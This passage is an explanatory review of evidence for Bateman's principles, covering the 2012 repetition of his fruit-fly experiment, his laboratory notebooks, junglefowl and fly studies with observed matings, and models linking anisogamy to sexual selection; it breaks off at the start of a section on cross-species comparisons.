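Gowaty and Hubbell took the argument from chance much further. In a chapter of the National Academies' *In the Light of Evolution* (2009), they wrote that Sutherland had found that sex differences in variance "could be due entirely to chance". Schärer, Rowe and Arnqvist (2012), in *Anisogamy, chance and the evolution of sex roles*, replied that this misreads him. Chance alone does not favour one sex. The sexes differ in Sutherland's model because he assumed that females wait longer between matings, and that difference also needs an explanation.

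Female fruit flies wait longer than males to mate again partly because they need time to recover energy before another mating can benefit them. A male's seminal fluid also contains substances that make his partner slower to mate again, which protects his sperm from a rival's. When researchers prevented males from transferring some of these substances, females mated again much sooner. The longer wait is therefore partly a result of competition between males over fertilisation. A simulation that starts with waits of 1 hour for males and 36 hours for females has no rule for this competition, but past competition probably helped produce the 36-hour wait.

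Schärer and colleagues trace such differences back to anisogamy. They argue that because eggs and sperm are different routes to reproduction, selection will never act in exactly the same way on males and females. The seminal fluid experiments are good evidence that the wait evolved, but not that the size of eggs and sperm started the process. *Why anisogamy drives ancestral sex roles* (Lehtonen, Parker and Schärer, 2016) gives stronger support for that step, with mathematical models that link smaller, more numerous sex cells to stronger competition for fertilisations.

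Even so, competition does not automatically lead males to put more into competing and less into care. Kokko and Jennions (2008), in *Parental investment, sexual selection and sex ratios*, point out that if mates are hard to find, a male might do better by staying to look after the young he already has. Non-random variance in mating success can make leaving the better option. If only large males mate, for example, a male who has mated once is probably large and can expect to do well again, whereas if mating is random, his first success does not predict later ones. It therefore matters a great deal whether the variation among Bateman's males was due to chance, which cannot be determined from his figures.

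### What chance leaves standing

Snyder and Gowaty simulated only the number of mates, not the number of offspring. Their simulation therefore cannot show whether males gain more from each mate than females do, which was central to Bateman's explanation.

The imaginary bottles can fill this gap if we assume that each female lays 60 eggs and that her partners father equal shares. She has 60 offspring whether she mated with one male or two, so the female slope is zero. A male fathers 60 offspring with a female who mated only with him and 30 with a female who had another partner, for an average of 36 per partner. Dividing by the means gives a Bateman gradient of 1 for males and 0 for females. The Jones index is 0.52 for males and 0 for females.

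Under random mating, the male slope is still as steep as Bateman's theory predicts. But nothing about these males affected how many mates they had, so sexual selection on them is zero despite the steep slope and high index. The slope measures how much a male would gain from a trait that brought him more mates. Finding out whether such a trait exists requires measuring traits as well as offspring, but the only traits Bateman recorded were his flies' markers and ages.

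Snyder and Gowaty called for new versions of the experiment that would use modern methods of identifying parents and compare the results with random mating. They expected males to vary more than females again, simply because females wait longer before mating again, and wanted to know how much of the difference would remain after subtracting the effects of chance.

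## The repetition of 2012 and Bateman's laboratory notebooks

Snyder and Gowaty also suspected that Bateman's marker mutations had distorted his counts. Most of these mutations are fatal in two copies, so a fly that inherits two different ones might also be frail. In the one bottle he published in full, only 19% of the offspring carried both parents' markers, instead of the expected 25%. Patricia Gowaty, Yong-Kyu Kim and Wyatt Anderson tested this by repeating the experiment with Bateman's method.

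### The same experiment, 60 years later

Gowaty and colleagues put 166 females and 166 males into 46 bottles, with three or five of each sex per bottle. They repeated only series 1 to 3, because the flies for the later series take many generations to breed. They found stocks of nine of Bateman's ten mutations and replaced the tenth, Curly-Lobe, with another mutation that deforms the wings. The parents spent three or four days together. The team then collected the offspring twice a day for two weeks and recorded the markers on all 8,093.

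Whoever mates with whom, a quarter of the young should carry both parents' markers. If double-marker offspring are scarce, either some of them died before emerging or someone misread their markers. The team also counted the young of monogamous pairs, with these results:

| Markers on the young fly | Expected | 46 bottles | Monogamous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents' | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Mother's only | 25% | 26% | 22% |
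| Father's only | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| Neither | 25% | 29% | 29% |

Offspring with markers from both parents made up less than 25% of the young in all 46 bottles and less than 20% in 44 of them. The counts also violated the rule that males and females must have the same mean number of offspring, since fathers' markers appeared in 3,646 of the young (45%) and mothers' in 3,350 (41%).

This apparent bias in favour of males depended on which markers each sex carried. In 37 of the bottles, the females carried Plum, Hairless and Moire (an eye-colour mutation) and the males carried Bar, Curly and Microcephalous, with two more markers on each side in the larger groups. In the other nine, the females carried Bar, Curly and Microcephalous and the males carried Plum, Hairless and Stubble. The published counts for those nine add up to 615 offspring for mothers and 532 for fathers, so the excess there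 favoured females. Bateman's own swap of markers between the sexes guarded against this bias.

### Mated flies that looked unmated

More matings go unnoticed when fewer offspring carry both markers. If the share of these offspring falls from 25% to 15%, the chance of missing a pair with ten offspring rises from about 6% to about 20%. For some combinations of markers, the share was well below 15%.

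By this method, 43 males and 21 females in the repetition had no mates. But 15 of those males had fathered 245 young that carried their marker, and four of the females had produced 17. The 15 males averaged 16 marked young each. A fly that inherits its father's marker has an even chance of inheriting its mother's as well, so the chance that none of 16 such flies would inherit both is 1 in 65,536.

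In one bottle, for example, three pairs produced 90 young, of which 41 showed only the marker of the Microcephalous male and 12 showed only the marker of the Moire female. None showed both, so both parents counted as unmated. They had almost certainly mated with each other, since no other male fits as the father of her young. Microcephalous flies often have no eyes and so cannot show Moire's eye colour. The team would have recorded the couple's offspring with both markers as carrying only the father's.

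If those 15 males and four females count as mated, 28 males and 17 females remain without mates, and the gap between the sexes shrinks from 22 flies to 11. Some of the remaining flies may have mated without leaving any marked young. Most of the errors involved males, which would make males' mating success look more unequal than it was. The Microcephalous marker probably contributed to this imbalance in the errors, because males carried it in 37 of the 46 bottles.

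### Pairs with no rivals

The monogamous pairs ruled out competition and choice as explanations for the odd results in the bottles, because each male and female had no one else to mate with. Gowaty and colleagues tested 25 combinations of markers with five pairs each and counted 12,005 young. Only 20% carried both markers, a shortage that competition for mates could not have caused.

The shortage also varied with the combination of markers. Double-marker offspring made up 12% of the young when a Plum female mated with a Microcephalous male, 25% for Stubble with Bristle and 29% for Moire with Bristle. A fly's apparent number of mates therefore depends partly on which markers its partners carry. If every combination lost the same share, the method would undercount mates but still rank the flies roughly correctly.

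The worst combination was Moire with Microcephalous, which produced no recognised double-marker offspring among 539 young. Most of the missing flies probably survived but were counted as having only the father's marker. Of the 539, 128 showed only the mother's marker, 145 showed neither and 266 showed only the father's, which is about twice the expected number. Gowaty and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify this combination because most of these flies had no eyes. However, misreading explains only part of the overall shortage. Without this combination, the share of double-marker offspring in the monogamous pairs rises only to 21%, and the share in the nine bottles without Moire flies was also 15%.

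Gowaty, Kim and Anderson (2013), in *Mendel's law reveals fatal flaws in Bateman's 1948 study of mating*, analysed the monogamous pairs further and concluded that young with only their mother's marker also survived poorly. Bateman's method would therefore undercount some mothers' offspring as well as hide some matings. In one extreme case, when Hairy-wing females mated with Bar males, only 13 of 368 young showed the mother's marker alone, although about 92 were expected. But all the mothers in these trials carried one set of five markers and all the fathers carried another, so the trials cannot show whether these young survived poorly because their marker came from the mother or because of the marker itself. The nine bottles with swapped markers suggest that the markers themselves were the cause.

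### What "no evidence" means here

The 2012 paper, *No evidence of sexual selection in a repetition of Bateman's classic study*, does not report a test for sexual selection, though its title could easily be read to mean that the researchers looked for it in their flies and found none. They did not compare the variances of males and females or calculate any slopes, because they considered the counts too unreliable. They also wrote that harmful markers, chance and sexual selection could all have been at work in their bottles at the same time.

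The repetition is therefore strong evidence that these mutations are poor tools for identifying parents, but it does not show whether male fruit flies compete more strongly for mates than females do. In HuffPost's *Sex Science*, Gowaty described the result more narrowly than the paper's title does, writing that the repetition "proved that an unreliable method produced biased results".

Denim and Tweed's *The living rainbow* (2012) is a biologist's response to Christopher Ryan, a co-author of *Sex at Dawn*, who had presented the repetition as a serious problem for evolutionary psychology. The post accepts that the repetition undermines Bateman's experiment but argues that it does little damage to the theory of sexual selection, which has support from other animals with better parentage data. It adds that anyone who rejects fruit flies as evidence for claims about human sexuality cannot use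 Bateman's mistakes as evidence against such claims.

In 2012 it was still unclear how badly the same fault had affected Bateman's own results, because Gowaty and colleagues had data from only the one bottle he had published. They thought it "probably safe to assume" that his other data were about as biased as their own, provided that this bottle was typical, but it turned out not to be.

### The notebooks

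Thierry Hoquet, a historian and philosopher of science, wanted to know how Bateman had arrived at his design. In September 2011 he visited the archive of the John Innes institution, which had moved to Norwich. Bateman's personal file there contained 103 handwritten pages with the counts for 65 bottles, including two that Bateman had left out of his paper. Hoquet transcribed the pages and analysed them with Gowaty and the statistician William Bridges in *Bateman's Data*.

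They first checked each bottle against the expected proportions. They excluded a bottle if the share of its young carrying both markers differed significantly from a quarter or was 21% or less, or if its mothers and fathers had significantly different numbers of offspring. This removed 27 of the 65 bottles, including all 17 from series 6. Two of the 27 had too many offspring with both markers.

The exclusions damage Bateman's famous second graph, which shows a flat line for females, because 17 of the 24 bottles used for it fail the check.

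For the rest of the experiment, the notebooks are more favourable to Bateman than the repetition was. Adding up the counts by series gives these shares of double-marker offspring:

| Series | Bottles | Young | With both markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,329 | 21% |
| 2 | 9 | 1,958 | 25% |
| 3 | 9 | 2,857 | 24% |
| 4 | 17 | 3,253 | 26% |
| 5 | 9 | 3,690 | 24% |
| 6 | 17 | 7,331 | 19% |

In series 1 to 5 together, 24% of the young carried both markers, close to the expected quarter. The bottle that Bateman chose to publish came from series 6, which had the largest shortage of such young. In the three series that Gowaty and colleagues repeated, 24% of Bateman's young carried both markers, compared with 15% of theirs. The stocks may have changed in 60 years, and half of the new bottles used a combination of markers that Bateman had not used in groups of three pairs.

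The chance of overlooking a mating depends on the number of offspring as well as the share. Bateman's bottles averaged about 70 double-marker offspring, compared with 27 in the repetition, so he was less likely to overlook one.

Excluding series 6 may have been unnecessary. Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty reasoned that if only 20% or 21% of the young carried both markers, between 16% and 20% of mated flies could go unobserved. But a mating goes unobserved only if none of its double-marker offspring survive, so losing a fifth of those offspring does not mean missing a fifth of the matings. The bottles in series 6 averaged 82 double-marker offspring, and no bottle had more than nine possible pairs.

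In Bateman's published bottle, three pairings produced no double-marker offspring: Curly with Stubble, Microcephalous with Stubble, and Microcephalous with Hairless. The monogamous trials provide a rough check on whether such offspring had all died. In those trials, about 20% of the young from each combination carried both markers, although the markers were swapped between father and mother. It is therefore unlikely that all three pairs in the bottle mated and every double-marker offspring died.

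### Thirty-eight small tests

Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty tested Bateman's three predictions separately in each of the 38 remaining bottles. The variance of offspring number differed significantly between males and females in three bottles and just missed the usual 5% cutoff in a fourth (P = 0.0516). The variance of number of mates differed significantly in one bottle, and the slope of offspring number on number of mates in none. They concluded that Bateman's data were inconsistent with his principles.

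This conclusion is weakly supported because 30 of the 38 bottles held only three flies of each sex, and the other eight held five. A test on so few animals will usually miss even a large difference. The following calculation, which does not come from *Bateman's Data*, estimates how often this would happen, assuming that offspring numbers follow a bell curve and that male and female counts are independent.

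Suppose males and females do not really differ. With three of each, the chance that the males' variance is more than *x* times the females' is

1 ÷ (1 + *x*).

A two-tailed test at the 5% level allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. Setting the formula equal to 0.025 gives *x* = 39, so the variance among the males in a bottle must be at least 39 times the variance among the females for the difference to be significant.

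Now suppose males really vary four times as much. The observed ratio will exceed 39 only if luck multiplies the true ratio by another 9.75, and the chance of that is 1 ÷ 10.75, or about 9%. With five flies of each sex, the ratio has to exceed about 9.6, and the chance of detecting a fourfold difference is about 21%. The expected number of significant bottles is therefore

30 × 0.093 + 8 × 0.21 ≈ 4.5.

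A fourfold difference is a reasonable guess. The median of the nine ratios that Bateman published was 2.9, and the median ratio in these 38 bottles was about 4.5. The table compares the results with what three possible true ratios would produce:

| Number of bottles, out of 38 | Sexes equal | Males vary 3 times as much | Males vary 4 times as much | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Males vary significantly more | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4 |
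| Females vary more, by any amount | 19 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 6 |

If Bateman was right about the variance in offspring number, he should have obtained significant results in three to five bottles, and he obtained them in four. He would have needed nearly 20 flies of each sex in a bottle to have an 80% chance of detecting a fourfold difference within it.

The second row is better evidence because it uses every bottle. Males varied more than females in 32 of the 38. If neither sex tended to vary more, the chance of a split at least that lopsided in either direction would be about 1 in 41,000. This calculation does not assume that the data follow a bell curve. In all eight bottles with five pairs, males varied 2.7 to 7.6 times as much as females, but none of those results was significant.

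### Tests that could not succeed

The tests on number of mates were even weaker. In 15 bottles, at least one sex had no variance, so there was no ratio to test. In bottles with three flies of each sex, a fly can have zero to three mates, so the largest possible variance is 3 and the smallest above zero is 1/3. The ratio can therefore never exceed 9, far below the required 39. Only seven bottles could have given a significant result, and one of them did.

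In one bottle from series 3, a single male mated with all three females and sired all 166 offspring that could be traced to a father. Each female had only him as a mate, so the females' variance was zero. This was the most unequal outcome possible, but the bottle was among those without a result, and the summary of *Bateman's Data* counts it among 37 bottles with "no sex differences" in the variance of number of mates. The number of mates varied more among males in 26 of the 38 bottles, more among females in three, and equally in nine.

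The slopes have the same problem, because no slope can be calculated for females if every female in a bottle has one mate. Male and female slopes could not be compared in 16 bottles. In 15 of the remaining 22, the comparison meant fitting one line to three males and another to three females, which leaves two degrees of freedom. The test statistic then has to exceed 18.5 to be significant, and the largest value in any of those bottles was 3.9. The notebooks therefore provide very little evidence about the third principle.

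Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty also compared the 38 bottles and found that those with more variance in number of mates had more variance in number of offspring, in females (r² = 0.25) as well as males (r² = 0.19). They presented this as evidence against Bateman, who had expected the relationship only in males. But the third principle is about individuals, and this correlation is between the variances of whole bottles. The bottles also differed in the number of flies, the number of days and the average number of young, any of which could raise or lower both variances together.

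### The case against combining the bottles

*Bateman's Data: Inconsistent with "Bateman's Principles"* acknowledges that the groups may have been too small to expose differences between the sexes. It also grants that with larger groups and adequate statistical power, Bateman's data "would provide more convincing evidence for his hypotheses". This concession appears late in the paper and is much weaker than the conclusion in its title.

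They had considered a combined test, including a count of the bottles in which males varied more, and rejected it for three reasons. First, a fly can compete only with rivals in its own bottle, so pooling flies from different bottles does not measure competition. Second, they argued that a combined result is valid only if the bottles are a random sample and the effect is consistent across them. Third, some bottles showed little or no difference between the sexes, which they took to contradict Bateman's claim that males always vary more.

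The objection about rivals is valid for Bateman's own analysis, which mixed flies from different bottles. It is weaker against counting bottles, because that method compares males with females within each bottle and then counts how often the males had the higher value. A medical trial might similarly compare two treatments at each hospital and then combine the results.

Without a random sample, Bateman's result cannot be generalized to all fruit flies, let alone other animals, but his bottles can still show what happened in his experiment. Females varied more than males in six bottles. Because the groups were small, some such exceptions would occur even if the true difference were the same in every bottle. A fourfold difference should produce about seven.

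Even a consistent excess of variance among males would not restore Bateman's explanation, because it could come from the females' longer wait between matings, without any competition. Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty also argue that sexual selection takes place within one sex, so a smaller variance among females does not establish that selection on males is strong. They cite the biologist Jeanne Altmann, who suggested that females may compete for better mates or healthier young rather than for more of either. Counting mates and offspring would miss much of that competition.

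### Replies

Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to the notebook study's statistics. *Bateman's principles* (2020), an essay in *Animal Behaviour*, described the validity of the principles as an open debate. It also objected that biologists regard field studies as confirming Bateman gradients, while no result seems able to refute them.

Gowaty and colleagues had proposed an experiment that could do better. It would use normal flies instead of mutants, identify parents from harmless stretches of DNA, record who mated with whom, and measure the traits of the flies that did well. It would also vary the number of flies and the time they spent together, to separate the effects of chance and competition.

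Davies, Janicke and Morrow carried out part of this programme in *Evidence for stronger sexual selection in males than in females*. They kept Bateman's basic design but studied normal flies, used an eye-colour marker only in the surrounding flies, and watched the matings. They found evidence of stronger sexual selection in males, as did McDonald and colleagues in their own groups of fruit flies.

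## Junglefowl and fruit flies with observed matings: what the slope measures

Bateman could not tell a male that never mated from one that mated but left no young. Researchers can do so when they watch the animals mate as well as test the parentage of the young. Their results mostly support the claim that the number of offspring rises more steeply with the number of mates in males than in females. But they also show that the usual method exaggerates this slope, and that part of the slope has little to do with how many mates a male gets.

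### Thirteen groups of junglefowl

Collet, Dean and colleagues (2014), in *The measure and significance of Bateman's principles*, studied red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken. They kept three cocks and four hens in each outdoor pen, which is typical of natural groups. They watched 13 groups for ten days each, in the early morning and late afternoon when the birds mate most, and recorded which cocks mated with which hens. They collected the eggs, incubated them for a week and used DNA to identify both parents of all 254 embryos. Reproductive success here is therefore the number of week-old embryos, not chicks.

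They first counted mates the way most researchers do, as only those partners with whom a bird had offspring (genetic mating success). All three of Bateman's principles held. The opportunity for selection (*I*) was about 0.79 for cocks and 0.46 for hens, and the opportunity for sexual selection (*I*ₛ) was 0.45 for cocks and 0.11 for hens. Each additional mate was associated with 4.23 more embryos for a cock and 1.87 more for a hen.

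Next they added the partners with whom a bird had mated without producing any embryos. This made a large difference, because 29.4% of the pairs they saw mating had no offspring together. Finally, for the cocks, they controlled for the number of eggs a cock's partners laid and for his paternity share, the proportion of his partners' embryos that he sired. The table gives the number of embryos per additional mate, with 95% confidence intervals:

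| Method | Cocks | Hens |
|---|---|---|
| Only partners with shared offspring | 4.23 (3.66 to 5.21) | 1.87 (1.15 to 2.59) |
| Adding partners seen mating | 2.82 (1.73 to 3.92) | 1.50 (0.44 to 2.45) |
| Also controlling for partners' eggs and paternity share | 1.67 (0.72 to 2.62) | – |

Using observed matings, before any controls were added, reduced the estimated slope by a third for males and a fifth for females. The Jones index, which Collet and colleagues report as a standardised gradient, fell from 0.81 to 0.60 for males and from 0.34 to 0.24 for females. With the controls added, the male slope was 40% of the original estimate.

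Collet and colleagues concluded that Bateman's principles are real but that the usual methods overstate them. However, the correction also weakens the evidence for a sex difference in slope. Their test of that difference (P = 0.002) used the genetic count of mates. When observed matings are included, the male slope is steeper by 1.32 embryos per mate, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to 2.8 if the two estimates are treated as independent. The male slope is still probably steeper, but the data from these birds alone no longer establish that. The sex difference in the spread of mates was more robust to the correction, with an Is of 0.34 for cocks and 0.03 for hens.

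### Why failed matings steepen the slope

An invented example shows how the genetic count inflates the slope. Four males each mate with two or four females. Some matings produce six young each and the rest produce none, perhaps because a rival's sperm fertilised the eggs.

| Male | Females he mated with | Females who had his young | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 12 |
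| C | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 18 |

The males with two mates average 9 offspring and those with four average 12, so the slope is 1.5 offspring per additional mate. Someone with only the DNA results would use the third column, where every male has exactly six offspring per mate, so the slope is 6. Dividing by the means narrows the gap, but the Bateman gradient is still 0.43 by the first count and 1 by the second.

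Most of the problem comes from male C, who found as many mates as D but failed to fertilise most of his mates' eggs. In the genetic count, this appears as a failure to find mates. The count therefore mixes success in mating with success in fertilising eggs. That may be acceptable in a study of both together, but a claim about competition for mates requires a measure of mating success alone.

The genetic count can also produce a slope for females when all of them have the same number of mates. Suppose every hen mates with all three cocks, and each embryo is equally likely to be sired by any of them. The average number of different fathers among *n* embryos is

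3 × (1 − (2/3)ⁿ).

That gives 1 father for a hen with one embryo, 1.7 for a hen with two, 2.6 for a hen with five and 2.9 for a hen with ten. Hens with more embryos therefore appear to have had more mates, even though every hen had three. The junglefowl hens averaged about five embryos each, few enough for this bias to matter. The bias shrinks as clutches get larger, so it should be worse in a bird that lays three eggs than in a fish that lays thousands.

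DNA revealed partners that the observers had missed, which made up 7.3% of all mates. The observers probably also missed some matings that produced no embryos. If so, even the corrected slopes are too steep.

The slope can also depend on the age at which researchers count the young. *Sexually selected dichromatism in the hihi Notiomystis cincta* reports slopes for 182 birds of a New Zealand species. The slope was steeper for males when reproductive success was measured as the number of eggs fertilised, but equal for both sexes when it was measured as the number of young that left the nest. By the later measure, males also no longer varied significantly more than females in reproductive success. The junglefowl study stopped at the embryo stage, so it cannot rule out a similar change later.

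### What else successful males have

The largest correction to the male slope in junglefowl was for paternity share. Cocks with more mates also tended to sire a larger proportion of each mate's embryos. Collet and colleagues attribute this to social dominance, which seems to let a cock mate with more hens and mate repeatedly with each one. Repeated mating replenishes his sperm in the hen's storage organs and gives him an advantage over rivals.

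The size of the correction makes sense given that each hen produced about five embryos. The original slope of 4.23 would mean that a cock sired nearly all of the embryos of each additional hen he mated with. If three cocks shared a hen's embryos equally, each would sire about 1.6, which is close to the controlled slope of 1.67.

The three measures together explained 96% of the opportunity for selection among cocks. Any study that measures all three well should find a similarly high figure, because a male's number of offspring is, by definition, his number of mates multiplied by their average number of offspring and by the share he fathered.

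Several studies of domestic fowl found that dominant males produce slower sperm than subordinates, which should help the subordinates when both mate with the same hen. Nine of the cocks took part in more than one group, and a cock's success relative to the others in one group poorly predicted his relative success in the next. Nine birds are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a cock's success depended heavily on which birds he was with, and selection on a trait is weak if the trait helps a male only among certain birds.

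How much such hidden advantages distort the slope depends on the species. Sanghvi and colleagues explored this by simulating males that mated with eight females on average, one after another. In the first of their nine scenarios, a male's number of mates was unrelated to anything else about him or his partners. In the other eight, it was correlated with one other trait:

- Males with more mates had larger sperm reserves, or smaller ones.
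- A higher proportion of their sperm could fertilise eggs, or a lower one.
- They passed on a smaller share of their remaining sperm at each mating.
- Their partners had more eggs, set aside more of their eggs for them, or kept more of their sperm.

They ran every scenario with and without competition from a second male's sperm, and with two ratios of sperm to eggs. One was based loosely on fruit flies (7.5 sperm per egg) and the other on junglefowl (100,000 per egg).

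The traits that distorted the male slope most were the number of eggs a male's partners had and the proportion they set aside for him. Without sperm competition, a male's offspring with each female equalled her available eggs or his usable sperm, whichever was smaller. A simulated junglefowl cock left about a million usable sperm in his first mate and about 86,000 in his eighth, while each hen had only 12 or 13 eggs for him, so the eggs alone limited his offspring. A simulated male fly left 630 usable sperm for his first mate's 100 eggs but only 74 in his seventh mate, so the sperm traits also mattered in flies. When a second male's sperm competed, all eight correlations distorted the slope in both junglefowl and flies.

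Even a strong potential confounder does not bias the slope without the correlation. Differences in partners' egg numbers were one of the worst confounders in the simulation, but in the real junglefowl they explained almost none of the variance in the number of offspring cocks had.

Sanghvi and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to record the order in which a male mates and compare how many offspring males have with their first female, their second and so on. A male's later matings cannot give him more offspring with his first female. So if males who end up with many mates have more offspring with their first female than other males do, the cause must be something else about them or their partners. In the simulations without a confounder, males with few mates and males with many had the same number of offspring at each position in the sequence.

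The second is partial regression, which estimates the slope among males that are alike in the confounding trait. In the simulations, this brought the distorted slopes close to the true one. It works only if the researcher has measured the right trait and that trait is a confounder, not a consequence of mating. Suppose a cock that mates with many hens runs low on sperm and sires a smaller share of each hen's embryos. His lower paternity share is then a disadvantage of having many mates, and controlling for it would hide that disadvantage.

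In junglefowl, dominance appears to increase both a male's number of mates and his paternity share. Controlling for paternity share is therefore reasonable when estimating how much an additional mate adds to his reproductive success, but it would be wrong when estimating the effect of dominance, which includes both benefits.

### Assigning mates by experiment

The most direct remedy is for the researcher to set how many mates each animal gets. Collet and colleagues did this to find out whether mating with several cocks made hens more productive or productive hens attracted more cocks. Males prefer laying hens, and hens are more willing to mate while they are laying.

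The daily records favoured the second explanation. If more mates made hens more productive, a hen should have laid more fertile eggs per day as she gained mates. Instead, the hens that eventually had more mates laid more from the start, and their rate did not rise over the ten days.

In the experiment, each of 13 hens mated with the same cock on three consecutive afternoons in one treatment and with a different cock each afternoon in the other. The order of the treatments was random. The number of eggs laid over the following week did not differ significantly between treatments (P = 0.69). The sample was small, but the researchers calculated that they had a 79% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one seen in the pens between hens with one mate and hens with two.

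The experiment suggests that most or all of the female slope arises because males seek out productive hens. The original analysis would have suggested instead that hens benefit from having about two mates and succeed in getting them. By the genetic count, hens had the most embryos with 2.26 mates, and the actual average was 2.14.

However, the hens mated three times in both treatments, so this experiment tested the value of new partners rather than of additional matings. *Hit or Miss*, a study of Japanese quail, tested both. The researchers controlled the number of matings, used only females that laid well and gave the birds little opportunity to choose. Males and females gained about equally from mating twice, which does not fit Bateman's third principle. But females gained as much from mating twice with one male as from mating with two males. A second mating, even with the same male, may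 simply be insurance in case the first fails to fertilise the eggs.

Such experiments are still rare, and Sanghvi and colleagues call for more of them.

### More males for each female

McDonald and colleagues tested whether the slope steepens when mates are scarce, as one might expect if it measures how much males gain from competing for them. They used 82 groups of fruit flies, each with six males and two females, four of each, or three males and five females. The flies mixed for four hours on each of three days while one observer recorded every mating. One male in each group carried a different eye mutation from his rivals, so his daughters had red eyes and theirs had white. This let the researchers count his offspring without DNA tests.

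The opportunity for selection (*I*) among these males rose from 0.85 where females outnumbered males to 1.56 where numbers were equal and 2.60 where males outnumbered females. The opportunity for sexual selection (Is) also tended to rise, but the increase was not significant and was no larger than chance would produce.

The Bateman gradient for males was clearly positive and did not differ between the three sex ratios (P = 0.80). For females it was flat at every ratio. These results, based on observed matings, support Bateman's third principle in the species he studied. But in relative terms, males gained about the same from an additional mate whether they had many rivals or few. A higher variance in offspring number did not mean that males gained more from each mate.

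The number of mates varied less among females than it would under random mating. Females may mate until they have enough sperm and then refuse further matings, or males may prefer females that have not yet mated. In either case, a female's number of mates would be a poor measure of her success in competition.

Some of the male slope in these flies may also come from a hidden advantage like the one in junglefowl. Males with more mates tended to mate with females that had fewer other partners, so their sperm faced less competition. McDonald and colleagues think this probably steepened the slope. They also watched the flies for only 12 hours in total, in small closed groups where one male's success directly leaves less for the others.

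The gradient can differ between populations of the same species, however. In *The effects of sexual selection on functional and molecular reproductive divergence*, Fromonteil, Rêgo and colleagues (2025) compared lines of seed beetles that had evolved in the laboratory for more than 190 generations. In some lines, the beetles had only two days to mate and reproduce, so most females mated once. In others, they could mate throughout life but females could not lay eggs until day 10, which gave males much more time to compete. The researchers put five males and five females together and recorded every copulation. In the lines with more competition, the male gradient was about twice as steep and the Jones index was 1.29, compared with 0.43 in the other lines.

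The beetle result does not contradict the fly result. The flies came from the same stock and differed only in which flies they were housed with for three days. The beetle lines had different evolutionary histories, and each was tested under the conditions it had evolved in, so the test cannot separate inherited differences from the effect of having longer to mate. It also included only 36 males.

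### When egg and sperm numbers are enough

Observed slopes include the effects of dominance, fertile partners, sperm competition and luck. Lehtonen's models show what remains when only the numbers of eggs and sperm differ. They start from a formula for the number of fertilisations when *E* eggs and *S* sperm mix, which other researchers had derived from the physics of colliding cells. Rearranged slightly, it is

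F(E, S) = E × S × (1 − q) ÷ (S − E × q), where q = e^(−a(S − E)).

The parameter *a* measures how easily eggs and sperm meet and fuse. If *a* is high and sperm greatly outnumber eggs, *q* is almost zero and the formula reduces to *E*, so every egg is fertilised. When *E* and *S* are equal, the formula becomes aE² ÷ (1 + aE). Swapping *E* and *S* leaves the result unchanged, so the formula contains no hidden assumption about the sexes.

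If one individual attracts *m* partners to its nest while all the others pair off, its number of fertilisations is

female: F(E, m × S)

male: F(m × E, S).

With fertilisation inside the female, a male with *m* partners has to divide his sperm among them. If everyone else in the population mates once, the formulas become

female: F(E, m × S)

male: m × F(E, S ÷ m).

Henshaw, Jones and Schärer (2022), in *Anisogamy explains why males benefit more from additional matings*, illustrate the models with females that make 10 eggs and males that make 100 sperm. They set *a* to 1 for efficient fertilisation and 0.01 for inefficient fertilisation. Putting these values into the formulas gives the number of fertilisations gained from a second mate:

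| Fertilisation | Sperm per male | Female gains | Male gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a nest, efficient | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| In a nest, inefficient | 100 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Inside the female, efficient | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Inside the female, inefficient | 100 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Inside the female, inefficient | 10,000 | 0 | 10 |

When fertilisation is inefficient, one male's sperm fertilise only about six of the ten eggs, so a female benefits from a second male's sperm. She gains more than a male does only if fertilisation is also internal. With 10,000 sperm per male, as in the last row, practically every egg is fertilised even when fertilisation is inefficient, and the ordinary pattern returns. Henshaw and colleagues doubt that the reversal occurs in nature, since animals with internal fertilisation are probably seldom so short of sperm.

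The formula can also include competition from other males' sperm. If everyone else mates *r* times, a male with *m* partners leaves S ÷ m sperm in each, alongside (r − 1) × S ÷ r from rivals. His number of fertilisations is

m × his share of the sperm in each female × F(E, all the sperm in each female).

If every other male mates once and fertilisation is efficient, a male who doubles his mates from one to two doubles his fertilisations from 10 to 20. If the others mate twice, doubling his mates from two to four raises his fertilisations only from 10 to 13.3, because he divides the same amount of sperm among more females and it competes with rivals' sperm. A female gets 10 fertilisations in every case. Lehtonen also applied the sharing rule to group spawning, with both sexes dividing their eggs or sperm among several spawnings, and females never gained more than males there either.

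Individuals in these models get additional mates without having to find or fight for them, so they are more like the hens in the mating experiment than the cocks in the pens. Henshaw and colleagues point out that slopes from freely mating animals also reflect how finding and fighting for mates reduces reproductive success. The models also leave out care by fathers. A male that helps to raise his young may lose some of them by leaving to mate again, which would lower the slope for males.

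The formulas also show why a greater difference between egg and sperm need not produce a steeper male slope. In *The correlation between anisogamy and sexual selection intensity*, Lehtonen and Parker (2024) point out that when every egg is fertilised, the share of sperm left over is 1 − E ÷ S. With 10 eggs, 90% of sperm go unused if a male makes 100, and 99% if he makes 1,000. Most animals have a far higher ratio of sperm to eggs than this, and raising it further changes the share almost not at all. The theory therefore predicts a nearly on-off difference between the sexes, not a steady rise with the ratio. Janicke (2024), in *Anisogamy and the Darwin–Bateman paradigm*, tested this with data from 48 species and found that neither sex's gradient was related to the size difference between egg and sperm.

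A steeper slope does not guarantee that males will evolve to compete more. *Anisogamy Does Not Always Promote the Evolution of Mating Competition Traits*, by Siljestam and Martinossi-Allibert, models immobile sea animals that release eggs and sperm into the water, as the animals in which the two sexes first evolved probably did. In the model, the size of the sex cells evolves together with a trait that helps the cells find partners at the expense of rivals' cells. When eggs and sperm were densely packed, males always evolved to invest more in competing. At intermediate densities, where many eggs went unfertilised, either sex could evolve to invest more, depending partly on how much the trait burdened each sex.

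## Comparisons across animal species

In mathematical models, either sex can gain more from mating again, depending on the assumptions. Finding out which pattern is more common in nature requires data from many species. Several meta-analyses have combined such data by averaging the results of separate studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. On average, sexual selection appears to be stronger in males, but species differ greatly, and females with more mates usually have more offspring too.

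### Sixty-six species

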